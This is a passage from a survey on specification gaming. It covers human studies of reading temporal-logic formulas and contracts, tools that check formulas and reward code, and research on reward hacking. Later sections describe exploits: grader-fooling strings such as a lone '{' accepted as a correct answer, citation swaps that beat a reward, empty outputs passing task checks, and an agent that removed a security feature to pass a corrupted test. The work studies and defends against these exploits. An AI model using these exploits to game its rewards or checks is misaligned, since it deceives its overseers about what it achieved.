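- It is invalid, because some plan that satisfies it loses the game.

A specification of the last kind has a hole that an agent could exploit.

Each participant answered 30 questions, drawn at random from 60, and earned extra money for correct answers. The average score was 13.6, or 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would have scored 33 percent. But half of the 60 specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent.

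Participants tended to mistake flawed specifications for valid ones. They were right more often than wrong about valid specifications, but wrong more often than right about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. That isn't enough to show that a specification is safe, because it may also allow a losing plan. This bias is especially unhelpful for preventing specification gaming, which requires the reader to notice bad behaviour that the formula accepts.

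Participants saw the specifications as raw formulas, as indented English text or as decision trees. They preferred the text, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. Formula length made no significant difference either, although the longest formula had only 49 symbols.

People who knew more about formal methods did better, but the correlation was modest (0.28), and scores varied widely among the 13 who rated themselves as familiar with the subject. These 13 were also very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, though with so few people the experiment could have missed a small difference. Siu and colleagues add that experts in formal methods rarely check specifications by hand, so their training may not prepare them for this task.

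### Constructing examples

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people judge specifications better if they have to construct examples. In the study's game, a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a stationary opponent. Each participant judged ten specifications as valid or invalid.

Two groups had to draw routes before answering. They needed three winning routes that satisfied the specification to answer "valid", and one losing route that satisfied it to answer "invalid". One of these groups got software feedback on whether each route satisfied the specification. A control group answered without drawing routes.

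| Group | Participants | Gave up | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 17 | 4 | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Routes without feedback | 18 | 3 | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Routes with feedback | 16 | 1 | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

The accuracy and time figures leave out the people who gave up. Overall accuracy was 65 percent, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the groups did not differ significantly. With about 14 people left in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 16 points or more, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

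The exercise may also have encouraged participants to look for safe routes that satisfy the specification, when they needed to look for unsafe ones. Suppose the specification is just F[0,30] goal. A participant can draw three safe routes that satisfy it and conclude that the specification is valid, but a route that passes right next to an opponent also satisfies it. The results fit this explanation. In the group without feedback, people who accepted an invalid specification were more likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it than people who rejected one. One participant used a better method: imagining a robot that wanted to get caught and asking whether the rules would stop it.

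### Why 65 percent is not an improvement on 45 percent

The later study's average score is 20 points higher, but its participants chose between two answers instead of three, so random guessing would score 50 percent rather than 33. The earlier study also gave no credit to participants who recognised that a specification was invalid but chose the wrong reason, whereas the later study would have counted that judgement as correct.

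A simple model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose a participant knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest. Then:

- with three answers, k + (1 − k)/3 = 0.45, so k is about 18 percent;
- with two answers, k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.65, so k is 30 percent.

The gap falls from 20 points to about 12. The remaining gap may not reflect better understanding, because the two studies used different games, formulas and participants, and Hurley and colleagues excluded the people who gave up. The route-drawing exercise also cannot explain most of the gap, since the control group already scored 62 percent.

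### Misconceptions about the operators

To validate a specification, a reader must understand the formula and then work out its consequences in the game. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied the first skill separately. First, 90 students wrote questions about linear temporal logic and answered each other's. The researchers then used the most revealing questions in three more rounds. The table shows how many answers were wrong.

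| Group | Explaining a formula in English | Writing a formula from English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used the logic | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

These rates probably overstate how often people get ordinary formulas wrong, because the researchers chose questions that had already produced many errors. Participants also had no software to test their answers. But the formulas were much shorter than a realistic task would need.

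When people wrote formulas, their most common mistake was leaving out a G. For the delivery robot, this would mean writing spill → F clean instead of G(spill → F clean). The shorter formula applies only to a spill at the very first step, so the robot could ignore every later one. Seven of the researchers' 58 written answers contained this type of error.

When reading formulas with "until" (U), about half of the 57 students wrongly thought that the second part does not have to happen. The formula ¬bad U goal requires the robot to reach the goal eventually, but under their reading, a robot that avoided anything bad and never moved would satisfy it.

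### A formula for "exactly once"

Another question asked for a formula saying that a red light is on in exactly one state. The same requirement could rule out the delivery robot's pickup loop. A natural attempt is:

F(pickup ∧ X G ¬pickup)

Although in English this seems to mean that the robot picks up the parcel and never does so again, it allows the robot to repeat the pickup any number of times, provided it stops before the last step. For example, the trace {pickup}, {}, {pickup}, {} satisfies the formula. The part in brackets is false at position 0, because another pickup follows, but true at position 2, because none does. F requires it to be true at only one position.

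Over ten steps, there are 1,024 possible patterns of pickups. The formula accepts 511 of them, and only 9 of those contain exactly one pickup. It also rejects a single pickup at the last step, because X is always false there. A correct version for finite traces is:

¬pickup U (pickup ∧ Xw G ¬pickup)

Here Xw is the weak "next", which is true at the last step. The first part of the formula rules out any earlier pickup. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) gives the corresponding formula for infinite traces, with an ordinary X. The paper also presents an automated tutor built to help learners with such misconceptions.

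Four of the researchers' answers in *Little Tricky Logic* contained this kind of mistake, and so did a published robotics paper. It came up again in a follow-up study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, where 14 people gave the same wrong formula. The study's 24 respondents from a symposium on finite-trace logic in AI got 34 percent of the written formulas and 20 percent of the English descriptions wrong, although some may have rushed because the organisers gave them only 15 minutes at first.

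Finite traces create traps of their own. One question in the follow-up study asked for a description of:

G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red))

On a finite trace, the formula is equivalent to G ¬red, although it seems to describe a blinking light. Each red state requires another red state two steps later, and the trace eventually runs out of steps. An agent could satisfy the formula only by keeping the light off. Seven answers, including one from the symposium group, missed this.

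### Program contracts and their explanations

Similar problems affect people who read contracts in a familiar programming language. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave 86 Python programmers short functions with postconditions written by a language model. The programmers correctly judged 74 percent of the correct postconditions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 in both cases, and more experienced programmers were no more accurate.

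In this study, a postcondition is "incorrect" if it rejects some correct result, so the 49 percent measures how well people notice conditions that are too strict. The programmers also rated how completely each correct postcondition described its function, which indicates how well they notice conditions that let wrong results through. Their ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with the number of bugs the postcondition could detect.

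One function returns a sorted list of the elements that two lists share. Its correct postcondition requires every returned element to be in both lists, and the result to be sorted without repeats. Ninety-two percent of the programmers who saw this postcondition accepted it. They were right by the study's definition, because every correct result satisfies it. But it has the same weakness as the contract in Lahiri's example, since a program that always returns an empty list would also satisfy it.

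Plain-English explanations did not improve accuracy overall. Comments that left out part of the condition made programmers more confident than no comment did, and less accurate than comments that matched the condition exactly. People's opinions of a specification are therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they understand it. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 postgraduate students rated machine-written specifications about as highly as the reference specifications, but the study did not test whether the students could spot an incorrect one.

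Careful review by a specialist can find errors that proofs miss. For *AuXSpec* (2026), one author compared 300 specifications in the proof language Lean with their English descriptions, one component at a time. Fourteen specifications had errors, and review alone found nine of them. In those nine cases, a proof had already shown that two versions of a postcondition agreed, but they agreed because both were wrong in the same way. Nobody knows how many errors the reviewer missed, but the result is better than the experiments with quick judgements would suggest.

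### Language models as readers and writers

Designers could also ask a language model to write or check a formula. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), models translated many requirements correctly after seeing only a few examples, but they often reversed the "if" and "then" in one requirement. This mistake is easy to overlook because the result still looks like a correct formula. Reversing the spill clause would give G(F clean → spill), which a robot can satisfy by never cleaning.

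*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could judge if a trace satisfies a requirement. The researchers wrote seven kinds of requirement in everyday English, in precise English, and in precise English with the formula added. Neither the precise wording nor the formula reliably improved accuracy. A model can be used for a second opinion, but it may misinterpret a formula even though the formula's semantics are exact.

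### Reading reward functions instead

These studies show that people can't easily tell what a formula allows, but they don't show that people would understand a hand-crafted reward any better. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), people chose between reward functions, and 55 percent of those who saw only the functions did no better than random at picking ones that would improve the agent's policy. The percentages suggest that there were only about 11 participants, and the task was too different from judging formulas for a direct comparison.

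There appears to be no published experiment in which people judge the same task from a formula and from reward code. Programmers may find code more familiar, but reward code is harder to judge because they have to work out which behaviour gets the most reward, whereas with a formula they can judge one trace at a time. A learned reward model is even harder to inspect because it has no clauses to read, so people can only try it on examples.

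## What tools can check in formulas, reward code and learned reward models

People may overlook loopholes in a formula because they stop checking once they find one good plan that satisfies it. Software can keep searching, but what it can find depends on whether the objective is a formula, reward code or a learned reward model.

| Question | Formula | Reward code | Learned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
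| Is it contradictory? | Search for one trace that satisfies it | Conflicting terms produce a compromise, not an error | Compare its scores on similar examples |
| Is it achievable? | Try to build a controller | Calculate the highest possible reward, or train an agent | Train a model and see |
| Is a clause redundant? | Check whether the other clauses imply it | Remove the term and compare the best policies | It has no clauses |
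| What is the strangest behaviour it permits? | Search for a satisfying trace with a named oddity | Search for the behaviour with the highest reward | Search for bad answers with high scores |
| What changes if a clause is removed? | Repeat the checks without it | Recalculate the rewards of test cases | It has no clauses |

### Contradictions and impossible demands

A formula is contradictory if no trace satisfies it, so a solver checks by searching for a trace that does. In the worst case, known methods take time exponential in the length of the formula. Formulas about unbounded numbers are harder still. *Translation of Temporal Logic for Efficient Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2024) gives an example in which x starts at 0 and a program adds either 1 or y to it at every step. The formula requires y to stay fixed at a positive value and x to eventually fall to −10,000.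 The usual translation replaces each inequality with a plain proposition, which hides the conflict. The paper's method finds the conflict by proving that x always stays above −10,000. No method can settle every such case, because whether a program can satisfy a formula of this kind is undecidable.

A formula can be free of contradictions and still demand something that no controller can guarantee. Suppose a robot runs indefinitely, starts at the door and moves at most one room per step. Its base is two rooms from the door, and its formula is:

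G ¬collision ∧ G F at_base ∧ G(call → X at_door)

If nobody ever calls, the robot can satisfy all three clauses. But if somebody calls while the robot is at its base, it can't reach the door by the next step, so a synthesis tool will report that no controller exists.

*Spectra* (Maoz and Ringert, 2019) presents a specification language with tools that help explain such a failure. One tool deletes requirements and repeats the check until it has a small set of requirements that cannot all be met together, but could be if any one were dropped. For the robot, this set contains the base clause, the call clause and the limit on movement. Another tool produces a counter-strategy, which is a plan the environment can use to make any controller fail. Here the plan is to call whenever the robot is at its base.

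Many tools use the GR(1) fragment because these checks require so much computation in full temporal logic. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) describes the complexity of GR(1) synthesis as polynomial, while Ehlers and Raman (2014), in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, call it singly exponential. The two descriptions are compatible because the complexity is polynomial in the number of states, which grows exponentially with the number of propositions. Each additional proposition doubles the number of states, so twenty propositions give about a million.

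### Redundant and missing clauses

A clause is redundant if the other clauses imply it. To check this, a solver looks for a trace that violates the clause but satisfies the others. In another of Heim and Dimitrova's examples, a counter goes up by 1 at each step unless an input makes it jump above 10,000. A clause requiring the counter to eventually exceed 10,000 is therefore redundant.

Ehlers and Raman test each environment assumption by removing it and checking whether the task is still achievable. They also check whether the assumption lets the controller succeed from more positions or reach a goal with less waiting. In one example, a robot travels between two corners of a building with two doors, and the designer assumes that each door will keep opening. The assumption about the upper door makes no difference to any controller that the tool would build. Either the designer forgot a part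 of the task that uses the door, or the door is useless, but the check doesn't show which.

Their most revealing test fixes one of the controller's outputs permanently at true or false and repeats the achievability check. They tried it on a robot that must visit a delivery area whenever it receives an order, where orders may arrive only after the robot has signalled "ready". The task remained achievable with "ready" fixed at false, so a robot could satisfy the formula by never signalling "ready" and therefore never receiving an order. The specification lacked the clause G F ready, which requires the signal to recur forever. Testing every output both ways requires two synthesis runs per output, which is practical for a small GR(1) specification.

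### Searching for strange behaviour

A designer who suspects a particular loophole can add it to the formula and ask a solver for a trace that satisfies both. For the delivery robot, the query could be:

F(pickup ∧ F deliver) ∧ G ¬collision ∧ G(spill → F clean) ∧ F(deliver ∧ X F pickup)

One trace the solver can return is {pickup}, {deliver}, {pickup}, in which the robot delivers the parcel and then takes it away again. Unless the delivery ends the episode, this trace satisfies the original formula and earns the full acceptance reward. The solver finds it easily, but only after the designer has thought to ask about this kind of failure.

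Tools can check for some common loopholes automatically. Ehlers and Raman add G F false to the guarantees to find controllers that win by breaking an environment assumption, as in the mazes. Nothing can satisfy that clause, so any controller that still wins must be breaking an assumption. Maoz and Ringert describe this problem as common, and Spectra includes a similar check that also identifies a minimal set of assumptions that cause it.

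Maoz and Ringert also describe a loophole they discovered only by running the controller. They had built a Lego forklift and specified five requirements, including avoiding obstacles and continuing to deliver cargo. The synthesised controller commanded a lift when the cargo was already lifted, which destroyed the lifting mechanism. A query about two lifts in a row could have exposed this beforehand. They added a clause against it after the accident.

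### Automatic refinement

Other tools change the formula themselves. AutoSpec, which Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025) present in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, works with SPECTRL, the language that builds long tasks out of smaller ones. When an agent succeeds at a subtask less often than the user wants, AutoSpec examines sample runs and tries four changes in turn:

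1. It shrinks the target area to the part that successful runs reached, and extends the forbidden area around places where runs failed. In one test, the target included a room with no way out, and this change raised the success rate from 15 to 85 percent.
2. It adds a waypoint about halfway along the route. This raised success on a long route from 20 to 90 percent.
3. It restricts the starting area to points from which runs tended to succeed, which raised success from 40 to 80 percent.
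4. It adds a detour through another part of the task, which allowed success in a test where the direct path was blocked.

In randomly generated buildings with 100 rooms, AutoSpec raised the success rate of the learning algorithm DIRL from about 20 to 60 percent. Average running time rose from about 240 to 390 seconds. AutoSpec could not help another algorithm that spread its exploration too thinly, because some subtasks had no successful runs to learn from.

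Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run satisfying AutoSpec's new specification also satisfies the original, so the tool can't make the task easier by weakening it. AutoSpec is useful for making a correct specification learnable, but it doesn't protect against a wrong one because it only intervenes when the agent's success rate is too low. If the original formula has an easy loophole, the agent will exploit it and succeed often, so AutoSpec will leave the formula unchanged.

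### Searching reward code for unintended optima

Reward code still returns a number when two of its terms conflict, as they did for the toaster robot. Checking which behaviour earns the most reward is more useful.

In a small world, software can calculate exactly which behavior earns the most reward by using dynamic programming. This method repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. On Adalat and Belardinelli's island, it would quickly show that waiting on dry land earns the most reward, and the designer would only have to notice that this is wrong. In a large world, designers usually have to train an agent and watch what it does, which reveals only the loopholes that this agent finds.

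*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) uses trained language models to search for loopholes in regulations and suggests that regulators could test draft laws this way. It adds that human experts would still have to verify every loophole a model proposes.

Designers can also test reward code on deliberately bad examples. Ray tested an arithmetic checker that accepted any response containing the right number. It accepted 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 28, and comparing numbers more strictly reduced it to zero, though only on the cases that the test software generated. An automatic search of ready-made responses found an exploit in the original checker within four attempts in all 100 trials.

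*HERALD* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward for language-model agents that search for documents and cite them. The reward was a weighted sum of seven terms, including answer quality, tool costs and a general penalty for suspicious behaviour. Liu and colleagues replaced a citation in existing answers with a citation to a real document that the agent had never retrieved. For 6.7 percent of 593 questions, at least one of up to eight altered answers scored as high as the original or higher.

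They then tried all eight combinations of three extra penalties: for answering without a search, for citing an unretrieved document, and for citing a nonexistent document. Only the four combinations that penalised citing an unretrieved document closed the loophole. None of the attacks on 593 questions succeeded, so the true success rate for attacks of this type is at most about 0.5 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

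A larger bundle of penalties worked less well, leaving successful attacks on 3.4 percent of questions. One of its penalties applied to documents that the benchmark's annotators had not marked as relevant, and swapping the citation could remove it. In one case, the swap lowered the score by 0.39 under the smaller reward. Under the larger one, it also removed a penalty of 0.8, so the score rose by about 0.41. Adding a penalty to a weighted sum can therefore make a bad behaviour more attractive. This can't happen when a designer adds a requirement to a formula with "and", because a trace that violated the original formula still violates the new one.

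Improving the reward had a limited effect on training. The check for unretrieved documents applied to 18 of 58,368 training runs, and agents trained with the stronger penalty did not cite unretrieved documents less often. Their citations became slightly more accurate.

### Checks that pass when nothing is there

Hand-written checks often decide whether a software agent's job is finished. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) found 47 defects in such checks across their own catalogue of 69 jobs, all in code that had already passed review. They describe all 47 as vacuous, but the count includes 2 checks that rejected good work and 11 that reported a fault in the work as a fault in the checking software. The other 34 accepted bad work, and 14 of those still did so after a partial repair.

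In one task, an agent had to correct a set of accounts. The check required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty file would pass, since both totals are zero and no transaction lacks a category. The agent's instructions were not to delete transactions, but the check did not enforce this.

Another check was supposed to catch invented legal citations. It searched only for citations to reports on a list of known law reports, so an invented case passed if its citation was to a report that wasn't on the list. The document then appeared to contain no citations that needed checking.

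Bhardwaj and colleagues found many of the defects by damaging correct work and testing whether the checks still accepted it. After they repaired the checks, all 209 damaged versions were rejected. They then froze the checks and damaged the work in new ways, removing the content but keeping the structure. The checks accepted 14 of these 60 versions (23 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 14 to 35 percent). One accepted version was a data-processing agreement with all the required headings but no text beneath them.

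The first count was 21 out of 67. Bhardwaj and colleagues reviewed all 21 by hand and excluded seven that were not defective. One check, for example, required that test programs contain no fixed pauses. Emptying the programs removed the pauses, so the result met the requirement. The software that created the damaged versions had wrongly labelled some of them as failures, and the reviewers found the mistake only by comparing them with the purpose of each job.

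### Conflicts between a task and its tests

A coding agent's tests may demand something that its task description rules out, so the agent can pass only by disobeying the description. Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, give the example of an agent that removed a security feature it had been told to keep, because a corrupted test failed when the feature was present. Their tool looks for such conflicts before the agent starts work:

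1. One language-model agent reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes an executable specification in Lean.
2. Another translates the tests into Lean, without trying to correct them.
3. A third writes a connector, which gives each test's inputs to the specification and compares the result with what the test demands.
4. Lean checks a proof that the specification fails at least one test. Any program that agrees with the specification must then fail that test too.

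In one task, a program had to print years with four digits, so year 1 should appear as 0001, but the corrupted test required 001. The Lean specification produced 0001, which proved that the test conflicted with the specification.

Biyani and Dvijotham planted conflicts in 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. They also asked a language-model judge to inspect the same code and tests, and took the majority of five votes. They measured false alarms on the original tasks, which had no planted conflicts.

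| Method and model | Detected | Certified by Lean | Missed | Undecided | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard, Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 49.6% | 6.6% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
| SpecGuard, Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 47.0% | 4.3% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
| SpecGuard, Kimi K3 | 58.5% | 47.9% | 8.6% | 33.0% | 12.0% |
| SpecGuard, GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 51.1% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
| Judge, GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.2% | – | 39.8% | 0% | 2.3% |

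With GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge detected slightly more conflicts than SpecGuard and raised fewer false alarms, but it also missed far more, because it always gave a verdict while SpecGuard left 34.9 percent of tasks undecided. A SpecGuard user who held back the undecided tasks as well as the flagged ones would stop about 92 percent of the conflicted tasks and roughly 24 percent of the sound ones, which may be a good tradeoff if people can review them. SpecGuard cost $0.26 per task and the judge cost $0.84. The judge approved two in five faulty test suites, which suggests that review by a language model alone is an unreliable way to clear reward code.

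Some undecided cases were unavoidable because, in 51 of the 349 tasks, the corrupted test checked behaviour that the description didn't mention. Among the wrong verdicts that Biyani and Dvijotham examined, 69 percent came from the connector, which matches the two translations to each other, and none came from Lean's proof checking.

A specialist audited 60 certificates, 15 from each model, and judged 52 faithful to the task, 2 weak and 6 spurious. All 30 from the two Claude models were faithful, compared with 12 of 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol and 10 of 15 from Kimi K3. In one spurious case, the test wrongly required an error message, but the connector returned "fail" without using that requirement. The verdict was correct and Lean accepted the proof, but the same proof would have worked for any requirement, so the certificate was vacuous.

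Biyani and Dvijotham also collected 22 genuine conflicts from recent software projects. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard detected nine, eight of which it certified, wrongly cleared one and left twelve undecided. This is a useful result on real code, but it covers only tests that contradict the description. A test that is too weak causes no conflict, because a correct program satisfies both the test and the description. SpecGuard would therefore not flag the Cowbell Packing contract.

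### Attacks on learned reward models

Benchmarks for learned reward models usually measure how often their judgements are correct. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, show why accuracy can be a poor guide to how safe a reward model is to train on. They studied language models that grade mathematical answers against a reference answer. Six of these judges were 93 to 99 percent accurate on ordinary answers, yet some accepted a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct solution.

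Lyu and colleagues predicted which of 14 such patterns a model would exploit first by calculating each pattern's exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

If a model writes "{" in 2 percent of its answers and produces 256 answers per step, a judge that accepts "{" on 63 percent of problems rewards it about 3.2 times per step. A judge that accepts it on 13 percent of problems rewards it about 0.7 times. In the 36 main training runs, no model exploited a pattern with an exposure (the average number of times it is rewarded per step) below 1.92.

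Models exploited a pattern in 12 of those runs, and the first pattern they exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted that pattern in only six. Accuracy was misleading, because on hard problems models exploited a judge with 97.9 percent accuracy in all three runs, but a related judge with 93.3 percent accuracy in only one. Models never exploited a pattern on easy problems. On hard ones, an accepted exploit is often the only rewarded answer in its group, so training reinforces it strongly.

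This audit takes little compute compared with a training run, but it can only rank patterns that are already on the list. Lyu and colleagues also had to add the patterns to the models' earlier training data. Without that, answers containing them were extremely rare, and the models did not exploit the judges within 300 steps.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a way to search for exploits without starting from a fixed list. One language model, the Hacker, learns to exploit a fixed reward model to get high scores. An Auditor learns to recognise these exploits from the reward model's internal representations, and then helps determine which answers earn reward in later training. This is a limited form of interpretability, because the representations may show that an answer resembles a known exploit without giving the designer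 a readable list of what the model rewards. Good answers also score highly, so telling them apart from exploits requires a separate standard for what a good answer is.
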